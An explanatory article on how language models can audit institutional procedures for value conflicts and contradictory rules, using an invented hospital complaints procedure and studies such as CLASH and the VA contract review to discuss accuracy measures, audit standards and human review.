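# Using language models to audit institutional procedures for value conflicts

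## What a value audit is and what is handed to the model

A value audit is a review of a written procedure for places where it works against values that it ought to serve. Hospitals, universities, companies and public bodies write procedures such as complaints policies, admission rules, disciplinary codes and clinical protocols. Most also have stated values, set out in a mission statement, a code of conduct or a preamble. Different people often write the procedures and the values. A board can promise openness in one document while a legal department tells staff to keep quiet in another, and years may pass before anyone compares the two.

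Until recently, such an audit could only be done by people reading the procedures. An institution can now also use a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that replies to a written instruction, called a prompt. The prompt can include a whole policy and a request to list its conflicts. How far the institution can trust that list depends on the kind of conflict it is looking for and how much of the work people still do.

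### Who audits procedures now

In American hospitals, an ethics committee or a wider ethics programme often does this job. Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed a sample of 600 hospitals and estimated that 97% had such a programme and that three quarters of the programmes led the periodic review of existing policies. The median programme had only nine person-hours a week for all its work, and respondents most often named a shortage of time, money or staff as their greatest difficulty.

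The American Medical Association's *Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions* (2022), part of its code of ethics, gives these committees an advisory and educational role. Their recommendations are not binding, though doctors who decline one in a particular case should explain their reasoning. Committees in religious or other mission-driven hospitals also have a duty to uphold the principles to which the institution has committed itself, which is close to a value audit.

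Companies and public bodies rely more on internal auditors, who check independently of management whether an organisation's controls work. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), has recently been moving them towards auditing conduct. The IIA's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025), which takes effect on 15 December 2026, sets a minimum standard for auditing the controls on how people in an organisation behave. IIA Nederland's *The IIA Releases New Global Practice Guide on Evaluating Ethics Programs* (2026) summarises a newer guide for auditors, which covers the design of codes of conduct and ethics policies and whether they have any effect. Public bodies also use impact assessors, who estimate how a policy will affect particular groups, such as disabled people, before it takes effect.

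According to Sambo and Pepple's *Organisational self-identity policy analyser*, policy reviews typically concentrate on legal and procedural compliance and overlook whether a policy fits the organisation's identity and ethos.

### Why institutions want to hand it over

The most obvious reason to use a model is the volume of comparisons. *CLASH* (2026), by As Sami, Tang and colleagues, describes a system that uses language models to look for contradictory rules across a collection of policies. One of their collections, 100 personnel policies mostly from a single local government's core rulebook, contained 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million possible pairs. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need some 4,300 hours to compare them all, and a hospital ethics programme with nine hours a week would need a little over nine years. In practice, human reviewers compare the rules that seem related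 and rely on memory for the rest. Once the system had narrowed the field to 490 pairs, OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 checked them in 73 seconds, which saves staff time even if people have to review the results.

Memory fails because different people revise different documents in different years. When one of them changes a deadline, a related policy may keep the old one. Policies also go out of date. *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation* covers 113 policies on new procedures and devices from the British National Health Service (NHS), 50 of which had passed their planned review date when the researchers received them. Guidance on a single subject may also be spread across several policies. *The management of patients who self-harm in adult inpatient mental health settings* reports that only nine of 45 English mental health trusts had a dedicated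 self-harm policy. Staff at the others had to piece the guidance together from policies on subjects such as ligatures and clinical risk. Carthey, Walker and colleagues were already complaining in *Breaking the rules* in 2011 that the growing number of NHS policies made it impossible to tell the essential from the irrelevant.

People who have to follow institutional policies notice when they conflict. Piscitello, Lopez Wolwowicz and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 intensive-care nurses and doctors in three American hospital systems for *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians’ Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw*. One nurse said that "a lot of the policies contradict each other", and another described six-hour stretches in which nobody could work out which policy was the right one. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common such conflicts are, but they do show how these conflicts can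 affect work on a ward.

### A hospital complaints procedure

An invented hospital's complaints procedure opens with three stated values (openness, fairness and speed), followed by four rules. The three values, each with a definition, form the audit standard, which is the list of values someone audits the procedure against.

- **R1.** Staff must tell a patient who has come to harm within 10 days.
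- **R2.** Staff must say nothing to the patient until the legal review ends, which may take 30 days.
- **R3.** Patients must hand in complaints in person, on weekdays between 9 and 4.
- **R4.** The ward manager investigates complaints about their own ward.

R1 and R2 form a rule contradiction, meaning that in some situation both rules apply and nobody can obey both. Here, that happens when a harmed patient's legal review runs past the tenth day. There is no problem if the lawyers finish in a week, which is one reason such a pair can stay in a rulebook for years. An auditor can find the contradiction without knowing anything about the hospital's values, but fixing it requires knowing them. Deleting R1 would remove the contradiction, but patients would then wait up to a month for the truth, and the procedure would serve openness worse than before.

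Staff and patients can follow R3 exactly, but it is a value conflict, meaning that following the procedure undermines one of the values in the audit standard, in this case fairness. People who work office hours or cannot travel have no way to complain. The rule may save the complaints office some trouble, but it does nothing for openness, fairness or speed. R3 does not mention work or disability, so an auditor has to use outside knowledge to work out who can be at the desk at 3 o'clock on a Tuesday.

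R4 is also a value conflict, but here the hospital gains speed in return. A ward manager knows the staff and the shifts and can start the same afternoon, whereas an outsider might need a fortnight. But the same manager may have drawn up the rota that led to the harm, so R4 trades fairness for speed. Reasonable people will differ over whether that is a good trade-off. An auditor can identify it and explain what each option gives up, but whether to accept it is a decision that a closer reading of the text cannot settle.

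Two other kinds of problem look similar. One is a breach of law. If a statute requires the hospital to inform harmed patients promptly, R2 may be illegal, whether or not the hospital claims to value openness. R4 could be legal everywhere and still be unfair. A lawyer has to answer the legal question by consulting the statute, and the value audit is still needed afterwards.

The other is a gap between text and practice. The clerk may have been accepting complaints by email for years, in which case R3 does less harm than it seems to. Or the hospital may rewrite all four rules without anyone noticing. Such gaps are common. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, which covers 16 English hospital trusts, reports that some policies were not widely known among staff and that staff knew others but did not follow them. When Piscitello and colleagues asked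 clinicians what influenced decisions on life support, none mentioned hospital policy until the interviewer raised it. The IIA's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) prioritises what is known to be happening in an organisation over what anyone intends. A model that has only the documents cannot examine what is happening, so it can audit only the text.

### How much of the work the model gets

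A finding is anything the model or a human reviewer reports as a conflict, and a false alarm is a finding that turns out not to be a conflict. The consequences of a false alarm or a missed conflict depend on the model's job.

A model used as a **search tool** only fetches passages. The complaints officer asks for every rule about what staff may tell patients, then compares them herself. She can discard an irrelevant passage in a few seconds, but a missing one can mislead her. If the search returns R1 without R2, which may be in the legal department's own policy, she will conclude that the hospital informs patients promptly.

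As **first reader**, the model goes through the whole procedure and people review only its findings. False alarms take up staff time, especially if someone has to call the lawyers about each one, but a person can dismiss them. If the model misses R3, nobody looks at R3, so the error goes unnoticed.

A **second reader** comes in after people have done their own audit, to catch what they overlooked. If the model also overlooks R3, the hospital is no worse off than it was without a model, provided its people still read as carefully as before, which they may not. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes language models as an aid to the committees that approve research on human subjects, but raises the concern that members will engage less deeply if they believe a system has already done most of the hard work. Knowing that a model will check the work afterwards could plausibly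 have the same effect.

When the model is the **sole auditor**, nobody checks its findings. If it misses R3, the hospital may tell the public that its complaints procedure is fair, and if it raises a false alarm, the hospital may rewrite a sound rule. With R4, the model would in effect decide how much fairness to give up for speed, which is more authority than the AMA allows a human committee. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would give a model much less authority. It could screen applications, draft a preliminary review, check a committee's decisions against its earlier ones and look things up during deliberation, but people would make the final determinations. Sambo and Pepple also kept a human check when they tried their software on 12 policies from two NHS hospital trusts. The software scores words from a list and is not a language model, and a human expert vetted each report before the policy's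 owner saw it.

### Measuring the errors

A model's measured accuracy depends on its prompt. *CLASH* planted 100 contradictions in the local government's policies so that the right answers would be known. GPT-5.1 then judged pairs of clauses that an earlier stage had flagged as suspicious. It raised 29 false alarms when the prompt contained only the two clauses, and 5 on the same pairs when the prompt also included the five clauses on either side of each. The added clauses gave the model the exceptions and statements of scope that usually show that an apparent conflict is not a real one.

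Results can also vary between runs, so one run is weak evidence of what the next will contain. A model usually chooses each piece of its reply with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce R3 as a finding in one run and not in another. *CLASH* set this randomness to zero, which makes repeated runs much more alike, though not always identical. Someone who pastes a policy into an ordinary chatbot generally cannot do this.

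Precision is the share of findings that are real conflicts, and recall is the share of real conflicts that the audit finds. With the surrounding clauses in the prompt, GPT-5.1 found 76 of the 100 planted contradictions, missed 24 and raised the 5 false alarms:

precision = real conflicts found ÷ all findings = 76 ÷ (76 + 5) = 0.94

recall = real conflicts found ÷ all real conflicts = 76 ÷ (76 + 24) = 0.76

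Either number is easy to push up alone. In the same test Phi-4, a much smaller model, judged the pairs without their surroundings and approved all of them. That gave it a recall of 0.92, since 92 of the planted contradictions were among the pairs, but 214 false alarms came along and precision was 0.30. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines the two and stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

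The harmonic mean for GPT-5.1 is 2 × 0.938 × 0.76 ÷ (0.938 + 0.76) = 0.84. For Phi-4 it is 0.45, whereas a plain average would give a misleadingly high 0.61.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a hospital may care more about recall. Without the surrounding clauses, GPT-5.1 had a lower F1, 0.77, but found 81 contradictions instead of 76. An institution that uses the model for a first read might well accept 24 extra false alarms to find five more contradictions, since its staff can discard false alarms but will never see the contradictions the model misses.

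Precision and recall both need an answer key. For R1 and R2 one can be written in a minute. For R4, or for the question of how serious R3 is, there may be only the opinions of several judges, and then the thing to measure is how well they agree. Raw agreement misleads here, because most rules in most procedures are harmless and two people who mark hardly anything will agree on nearly everything. Kappa corrects for that:

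kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 rules as conflicts, but only 4 of those rules are the same. Both leave 84 rules unmarked, so they agree on 88 of the 100, or 0.88. If each had marked a tenth of the rules at random, they would agree on average on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Sambo and Pepple report that their software agrees with experts over 90% of the time, but this is a raw percentage. A reader would have to know how often each label came up before comparing it with a kappa.

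The same formula works for two runs of one model. A high kappa then means that the findings are repeatable, but they can still be wrong. For example, the runs agree perfectly about R3 if the model overlooks it every time.

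## Choosing the values to audit against

R1 and R2 contradict each other whatever the hospital values, but R3 and R4 are conflicts only if somebody has written down or assumed a value that they work against. The findings therefore depend on which values the audit uses. The hospital could use its own three stated values, the law or a professional code, the values of the people the procedure affects, or a general taxonomy, which is a ready-made list of values. If it gives the model no list, the model supplies the values itself.

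| Audit standard | R3 (complaints in person, weekdays 9 to 4) | R4 (ward manager investigates own ward) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated values | Conflict with fairness | Conflict with fairness, in exchange for speed |
| Law or professional code | Possibly a breach for disabled patients, probably not for office workers | Often nothing in law, but a breach of any code that bars conflicts of interest |
| Values of those affected | Conflict for patients who cannot come | Patients may fear reprisals, while staff may prefer a manager who knows the work |
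| General taxonomy | Depends on whether the list includes fairness | Depends on whether the list includes impartiality |
| Whatever the model brings | Varies with the model and the prompt | Varies with the model and the prompt |

### Stated values, the law and the people affected

A hospital's stated values are the natural first choice, since it can hardly object to being held to them. But mission statements are short and vague. "Fairness" might mean that everyone can reach the complaints desk or that nobody investigates their own ward, and a model given only the word has to pick a meaning. The list may also be incomplete. If the hospital professed only openness and speed, R3 would pass, and a hospital that wanted a clean report could drop fairness to get one.

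The hospital cannot trim a statute or a professional code in this way, and courts or professional bodies have often spent years working out what the terms mean. But the law sets only a minimum, and it tends to protect particular groups. Disability law in many countries would help a patient who cannot travel, but not one who loses a day's pay to hand in a form. R4 would violate a code that bars conflicts of interest, regardless of the time the rule saves.

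Patients suffer when a complaints procedure is bad, and they may care about things the board didn't think to list. A patient still on the ward may worry that the manager will treat her worse for complaining, a concern that none of the three stated values quite covers. Nurses are affected too and may want an investigator who understands what a night shift is like. To use these values as a standard, the hospital has to interview people and then reduce hours of conversation to a list. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested whether a model can do that second step.

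In *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization*, Van der Veek (2026) gave three small models 20 transcripts in which people discussed public-safety decisions with a chatbot. Two human coders had found eight values in the transcripts, including privacy, fairness and trust. The models agreed well with the coders on which values appeared in each conversation, with a kappa of 0.808 or more. They did much worse at ranking the values (0.57 at best) and at rating how important each one was to the speaker (0.513 at best). The two coders had reached 0.82 and 0.86 with each other on those tasks before they discussed their differences, so the transcripts contained enough evidence for consistent answers. The models' rankings also matched each other (0.62 to 0.70) better than they matched the human ones. A hospital that took agreement among three models as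 confirmation could therefore easily be misled.

The other thesis comes closer to an audit. Singh (2026), in *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, also asked models to find value tensions, which are conflicts between two legitimate values, such as fairness and speed in R4. Singh first tuned the prompts on five British parliamentary debates, using a small model from Meta. By the last round, about nine in ten of the values the model reported matched the human annotations, but only one in eight of the tensions did. The model kept mistaking a single speaker weighing two options for a tension. The final test used three other small models to find values, tensions and points of agreement in six invented discussions. The best combination of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.576.

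That score is low, but Singh's two human coders, working separately, scored only about 0.5 against each other. Singh's models were also about two years old at the time. A current model would probably do better, but it still couldn't agree with both coders where they disagree with each other. For the hospital, it makes sense to have a model collect values from the interviews and have people decide which matter most.

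### General lists of values

With an existing taxonomy of values, auditors can skip the interviews and compare results between hospitals, and they may find a value that the board forgot. The best-known taxonomy comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human motives into ten basic values, including security, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other. However, the list describes what motivates individuals, and it has no obvious place for quick decisions or impartial investigators. Longer lists exist, including one of 3,307 values that researchers have used to stress-test models, but that is too many for a hospital to define.

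*PROTECT* (Mittal, Nagaralu and Dandapat, 2025) presents a taxonomy of values for organisations. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed values, with definitions, from several starting points, including Schwartz's list, settings in Microsoft's compliance software and its own general knowledge. A clustering program then sorted the definitions into 21 groups by similarity, and GPT-4 named and defined each group. The values range from integrity and accountability to calmness. In a survey of managers and leaders, 93% agreed that all 21 were important and that the list was complete.

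PROTECT does not include fairness, equality or justice. A model auditing against it might still object to R3 under "empathy" or "respect". But the list also includes "compliance", which it defines partly as keeping to company policies, and any rule the hospital issues, including R3, would meet that part of the definition. "Confidentiality" could even count in favour of R2. The managers who called the list complete don't have to take a morning off work to complain. Mittal and colleagues built PROTECT to keep AI systems in line with company policy, and the omission may matter less for that purpose, but it makes the list a poor choice for judging whether the policy itself is good.

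Sambo and Pepple's analyser has a narrower standard. It scores how strongly a policy's wording conveys commitment, engagement and empowerment, by looking for words such as "uphold", "consult" and "authorise" and at how they combine. This suits their aim of helping policy owners write in a tone that fits the organisation's identity. In a value audit, however, it would give higher scores to courteous wording. Suppose the hospital rewrote R3 to say that "we" warmly invite patients to contribute their feedback at "our community desk" on weekdays between 9 and 4. The new version would probably score higher, even though it would exclude the same people.

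Even with a good list of values, the model has to recognise them in a text. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Twenty models had to name the value each text expressed most clearly, then two alternatives. Their first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among the three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, had a first-choice accuracy of 85.9%. About half of the wrong answers were neighbours of the right value in Schwartz's circle of values, roughly twice the share expected from the models' general preference for certain labels.

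The answer key may be unreliable because two other models wrote it. Two human annotators then checked each text, and at least one agreed with the key on 95% of them. But the annotators chose the same value as each other on only 62.4% of the texts (a kappa of 0.58), so a perfect score would not mean much.

One of the confusions is directly relevant to R3. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of the universalism texts, and one model did so in 80% of them. They made the opposite mistake in only 2.9% of the benevolence texts. As Chetvergov and colleagues point out, mistaking universalism for benevolence can turn a demand for equal access into a story about charity. If R3 is merely unkind, the clerk can make an exception for a wheelchair user who telephones, but if it is unfair, the hospital has to give everyone another way to complain.

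The test prompt contained only the names of the values. Van der Veek cites earlier work by Brigola in which small models identified values more accurately when each was described, so a hospital can probably avoid some of this confusion by writing definitions.

### The values a model brings with it

An auditor can also paste in the procedure and ask what is wrong with it, with no preparation. The answer may be useful, because the model was trained on many complaints about hospitals and might raise the fear of reprisals even if nobody had listed it. This takes little extra work alongside a proper audit, but it is hard to defend as the only check because nobody can say what standard the model applied.

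The answer also depends on which model the hospital uses. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues put statements about business ethics to five models, 100 times each, and asked them to rate their agreement from 1 to 9 (*A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, August 2025). One statement was "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters". Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.81, GPT-4o 2.69 and Mistral 7B 2.86, while DeepSeek V3 averaged 6.96 and LLaMA 3.3 averaged 7.43. If those attitudes carry over to auditing, a company could avoid an awkward finding about its treatment of suppliers by switching models.

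It is uncertain whether they carry over. LLaMA also gave the maximum score, all 100 times, to the statement that being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do. A person could not easily believe both statements. The models' answers were also inconsistent across the questions about short-term gains, so Ontrup and colleagues analysed single statements instead. The study is good evidence that models differ, but weaker evidence that any of them has a settled view of business.

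Ontrup and colleagues then told each model that it was an employee of an organisation with one of four cultures, which changed the answers considerably. The models agreed most strongly that social responsibility and profit are compatible when the culture was family-like, and least when it was competitive and results-driven. An institution can therefore steer a model away from its defaults, which is the purpose of writing an audit standard. It can also do this by accident, for example by pasting in a preamble about beating the competition. Giving the models the same description of a culture did not make their answers converge, and on several questions the answers moved further apart, presumably because a general description leaves a lot to fill in.

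To account for this dependence on context, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put every question to each of 106 models against 625 different backgrounds, for a total of about 31.8 million queries. A hospital cannot map its model's values on that scale before auditing a complaints procedure.

A fixed list does not remove the differences between models, because some also assign values more readily than others. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), two models applied Schwartz's ten values to the same 588 morals that people had drawn from stories. GPT-4o assigned no value to 35.9% of the morals, compared with 4.8% for Google's Gemini. Given the hospital's rules, a model like GPT-4o might miss relevant values, while one like Gemini might list values that barely apply.

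### The Veterans Affairs contracts

A 2025 review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a vague standard. A presidential order had given federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting unit, wrote a program that used OpenAI models to mark contracts as "munchable", his word for fit to cancel. He had a first version on his second day in the job. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, from June 2025, reproduces much of the prompt. The program reviewed contracts rather than procedures, but the task was similar because the models had to read a text and compare it with a standard.

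The prompt contained instructions to extract basic facts, such as the supplier and the contract's value, and then sort contracts by their distance from patients. Contracts for direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, were not munchable, and neither were those for "necessary consultants" whose work the department could not take over. Contracts were munchable if they were "multiple layers removed from veterans care", covered services that the department's own employees could easily provide, or were for diversity initiatives. The prompt did not define what made a consultant necessary, how to count layers or what counted as a diversity initiative. It listed services that staff could easily take over, such as call centres and basic IT support, but did not include information on whether the department had people free to do the work.

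The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including some for internet connections. The model classified these as several layers removed from clinical care and as something the department could probably provide itself. The first classification is reasonable given the prompt's wording, but it is also absurd, because a modern hospital cannot run without a network. The prompt measured how far a service was from the patient, but it should have measured whether the patient's care depended on it.

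The standard also contradicted itself. It protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management", the usual name for the hospital department that maintains such equipment, as munchable. It exempted a long list of audits and compliance reviews, but the model still flagged many of them as "soft services". Writing detailed exceptions does not guarantee that a model will apply them. Someone had also added clarifications after earlier errors, but ProPublica found that they dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag, not those it had flagged by mistake.

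Better definitions would not have prevented every mistake. The program used an old model that the department already had under contract, and showed it only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. In one case the model found no facts about a contract, assumed that it covered administrative support and marked it munchable. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The prompt included an instruction to write "Not found" for a missing fact, but the published instructions contain no verdict for a contract the model could not assess.

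Lavingia told ProPublica that the department cancelled nothing without human review. Reporters identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that it cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. After two senators asked for an investigation, the department's inspector general reported in September 2026 on the cancellation drive as a whole. The department had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, and officials said this had done no harm (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) contrasts that value with the $120.9 billion the department first reported. The reviews generally met the requirements for ending a contract, but some staff had only hours to do hundreds of them (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown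 gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). These figures cover the whole drive, so they don't show how many contracts the department would have kept without the model.

### A standard for the hospital

The hospital can keep its three stated values and use the other sources, such as patient interviews, to define them more precisely. Lawyers can check the legal duties separately. In the standard below, each value has a definition, a rule that clearly conflicts with it, and a borderline rule with a decision on whether it conflicts. The example rules are not in the complaints procedure. If R3 were one of them, the model could find it by matching the words, and the hospital would not learn whether the model can apply the definition.

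- **Openness.** The hospital tells patients what it knows about their care, including its own mistakes, without waiting for them to ask.
  - *Clear conflict:* "Patients may see an incident report on written request." A patient who has never heard of the incident cannot request the report.
  - *Borderline:* "Staff do not name the colleagues involved until the investigation ends." This is not a conflict as long as the patient learns what happened. It becomes one if staff also hold back the facts.
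- **Fairness.** Anyone can complain with about the same effort, whatever their health, working hours, language or income. Nobody investigates or decides a complaint in which they have a personal stake.
  - *Clear conflict:* "The complaint form is available in English only."
  - *Borderline:* "A doctor from another department reviews the complaint." This is not a conflict unless the two doctors work together regularly. If the text does not say, the model should answer "cannot tell" and name the missing fact.
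- **Speed.** No complaint waits while nobody is working on it.
  - *Clear conflict:* "The complaints panel meets once every three months."
  - *Borderline:* "The investigator may take 10 days to obtain an outside expert's opinion." This is not a conflict, because someone is working on the complaint during that time.

The model may answer "cannot tell" for any value, so it doesn't have to guess as it did with the ceiling lifts. The standard does not rank the values. If the board wants fairness to outweigh speed, it has to say so itself, because the models in Delft did badly at ranking.

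Under this standard, R3 conflicts with the first sentence of the fairness definition and R4 with the second, though R4 still has speed in its favour. Without the second sentence, the audit would report nothing about R4. The board should therefore approve the definitions, not just the three words.

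## Finding rules that contradict each other

The hospital can look for rule contradictions without an audit standard, because R1 and R2 clash whatever it values. Within the complaints procedure this is quick. Four rules make six pairs, and a person or a model can go through them one at a time. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rules:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The local-government policies used by As Sami and colleagues contain 1,755 clauses, which form 1,539,135 pairs. A hospital with twice as many clauses would have about four times as many pairs.

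A fast model could check every pair, but its false alarms would far outnumber the real contradictions it found. If it wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a thousand, which would be an excellent error rate, it would raise about 1,500 false alarms. If the policies contained ten real contradictions and the model found them all, the hospital would still have to pick them out from those false alarms. Sami's system therefore uses little compute to discard nearly all the pairs before a strong model checks the rest.

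### What counts as a contradiction

Under the definition that As Sami and colleagues use, two clauses contradict each other if both apply to some situation and no course of action can satisfy both. R1 and R2 meet both conditions when a legal review is still open on the tenth day. A leave policy for lecturers and a stricter one for temporary staff meet the second condition but not the first, because no employee is subject to both. Two rules can also apply to the same person and differ without contradicting each other. A nurse who has to report an accident to the ward manager within a day and to the safety office within a week can do both.

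The 100 clauses that the researchers planted in the local government's policies contradicted existing rules in several ways. Some negated a rule or changed a number or a deadline. Others gave the final say to a different official, prescribed a different procedure for the same task, permitted what another rule prohibited, or added a special provision that conflicted with a general rule. About half contradicted a clause in the same document, and the rest a clause in a different document.

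### From 1.5 million pairs to 490

Imagine that the hospital runs this system on all its policies, and that R2 is in the legal department's own policy, far from R1.

A program first splits every document into sentences and drops fragments shorter than 15 characters, which are mostly headings and numbering. Each remaining sentence counts as a clause. Splitting can separate a rule from the context needed to understand it. In the legal policy, R2 might read "They must say nothing until the review ends", and a reader who saw only that sentence couldn't tell who "they" are or what is under review.

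GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, therefore writes a sentence of context for each clause, using a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. For R2, it might write, "Forbids staff to speak to harmed patients during a legal review." The system puts this sentence in front of the clause.

An embedding model then turns each clause and its context into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system can look up the clauses most similar to R1 without having a language model read them all. With the context sentences, the 20 nearest clauses included the right one for 98% of the planted contradictions in a second collection, the personnel regulations of the University of South Florida, compared with 74% without them. On the local government's policies, context raised the figure only from 80% to 81%.

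Similarity alone is a poor guide, because a rule often resembles harmless rules on the same subject more than it resembles the rule that contradicts it. To correct for this, GPT-5 mini also invents an opposite for each clause. For R1 this could be "Staff must not tell a harmed patient anything for the first 30 days." The system takes the 50 clauses nearest to R1 and ranks them again:

score = 0.5 × similarity to R1 + 0.5 × similarity to the invented opposite

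If R2 has a similarity of 0.62 to R1 and 0.84 to the opposite, it scores 0.73. A harmless rule that staff must record a patient's injuries within 10 days might have similarities of 0.74 and 0.58, for a score of 0.66. R2 now ranks above this rule, though it ranked below it on plain similarity. On the local government's policies, this step raised the share of planted contradictions for which the right clause appeared in the top 20 from 81% to 88%.

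The system keeps the best 25 candidates for each clause. That makes 43,875 pairs, or about 31,000 without duplicates, which occur when two clauses are each among the other's candidates. This eliminates about 98% of the possible pairs. GPT-5 mini then screens the rest in batches, with instructions to keep any pair that might be a contradiction. On the local government's policies, 490 pairs remained, including 92 of the 100 planted contradictions, and the later stage could not recover the other eight.

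Finally, a stronger model judges each surviving pair separately, with the five clauses before and after each rule. If the clause after R2 is "This does not apply to notices under the complaints procedure", the model can rule out a contradiction. But the extra text can also lead it to dismiss a real one. GPT-5.1 rejected 16 of the 92 planted contradictions that reached it, usually on the grounds that the two clauses governed different situations. It could make the same mistake with R1 and R2 by concluding that the legal department's policy covers only patients who sue.

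### How well the system worked

Adding the surrounding clauses removed most of GPT-5.1's false alarms on the local government's policies, but the model also found five fewer contradictions, giving it a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. On the university's regulations, adding them cut false alarms from 29 to 6, and the model found 43 of the 50 planted contradictions either way. More context does not always help. With ten clauses on each side instead of one, the recall of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick on the local government's policies fell from 0.76 to 0.62, while its precision barely improved.

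The models missed more contradictions when the two clauses were in different documents. In the local government's policies, they found 82% to 94% of the planted contradictions within a single document, but only 55% to 59% of those between two documents. If R2 is in the legal department's policy, the hospital's chance of finding the contradiction is therefore not much better than even. The gap was smaller at the university, where the models found 74% to 83% of the contradictions between documents. The models also found fewer of the subtle contradictions, which depend on scope, authority or an implied duty, than of the obvious ones. The difference was 12 to 22 percentage points in the local government's policies and up to 11 in the university's.

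Pasting a whole policy into a chatbot, as many people would, skips these stages and produces many false alarms. When As Sami and colleagues tried this with Llama-4-Maverick and Mistral-Large, recall was above 90%, but precision was below 14%, with seven or eight false alarms for every real contradiction. The models received one document at a time, so they could find only contradictions within a document. F1 was between 0.20 and 0.23, while the staged system scored between 0.64 and 0.81 on the same contradictions.

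The researchers call this output impractical for human review. That is true for someone auditing the whole collection, but across 100 documents it averages three or four false alarms per document, which the owner of one policy might accept for the higher recall. GPT-5.1 might have been more selective, but this comparison did not include it.

Giving the model more tools did not help either. Letting it search the policies while judging a pair lowered the best F1 on the local government's policies from 0.84 to 0.69. Having several models debate each pair did no better. The researchers think that searching more widely gave the model unrelated text, which it used to explain conflicts away. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, report a similar result from a system for police policies. Letting a model fetch extra context corrected 24 of its verdicts but made 24 others wrong, at nearly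 four times the cost.

The hospital also can't assume that staff will discover a contradiction by asking a chatbot an ordinary question. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six models on tax cases, some of which contained contradictory facts. The strongest models reported the contradiction when asked to check a case, but when asked to solve it, they gave the answer they would have given without the contradiction, and no warning. A nurse who asks when to inform a patient may likewise get the answer "within 10 days" with no mention of R2. A separate request to look for contradictions takes one more call to the model.

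### Five contradictions nobody had planted

Findings that matched no planted contradiction could still be real, so As Sami and colleagues had four models vote on them and then checked the shortlist by hand. Three of the findings from the university's documents were real, and none from the local government's were. The researchers also ran the system on 27 volumes of the US Department of Defense's rules for civilian staff, without planting any contradictions. Two of the 30 candidates were real.

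- Two university policies name different forms for the same discrimination report.
- One university regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to file a grievance over their dismissal. Another allows non-permanent employees to file one if the university has misapplied a regulation.
- A third regulation requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive any pay increase. It also promises people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed.
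- One Defense Department volume requires a rating of "Fully Successful" for a performance bonus, while another requires "Achieved Expectations" with every element of the job met.
- One volume puts people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses. Another requires managers to choose the spouse if he or she is among the best-qualified candidates.

These contradictions vary in importance. A clerk can settle which form to use, but someone who has just lost a job needs to know whether they can appeal. The rule on pay increases may not be contradictory at all, since an employee who has returned from leave is in pay status again. The last contradiction is the most like R1 and R2, because deleting either rule would resolve it, but someone has to decide which group should come first.

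The five cases show that the system can find contradictions the institutions had left in their rules, but not what share of them it finds, because nobody knows how many more there are.

### Finding a pair is harder than judging it

Results in other studies range from near-failure to near-perfection, partly because the studies set the models different tasks. The easiest task is to judge whether two rules that someone has already picked out contradict each other. *Detection of Contradictions and Inconsistencies in Regulatory Documents using Prompt-Engineering* (Schumann, Marx Gómez and Pargmann, 2026) tested seven models on this task, using real company regulations. A prompt with 26 detailed rules reached an F1 of 0.851, close to the 0.862 of a model trained on labelled examples.

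Baker and colleagues' tests of the police system, on about 84 documents from one American department, show how much harder it is to find a conflicting pair of rules than to recognise one. The system recognised 88.5% of the conflicts when it was given the right pair or had to pick the matching rule from a short list, but found 61.5% when it had to search. The 61.5% came from the better of two search designs, in which a cheap model compares every section of one document with a list of the rules in another, and a stronger model checks what the first one flags. The other design, like As Sami's, looked up similar passages first, and it found an estimated 42% to 46%.

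Searching for similar rules can miss contradictions. For example, one police rule forbids narcotics officers from ever wearing uniform off duty, and another requires officers to wear it on extra-duty jobs. Neither was among the 20 rules most similar to the other.

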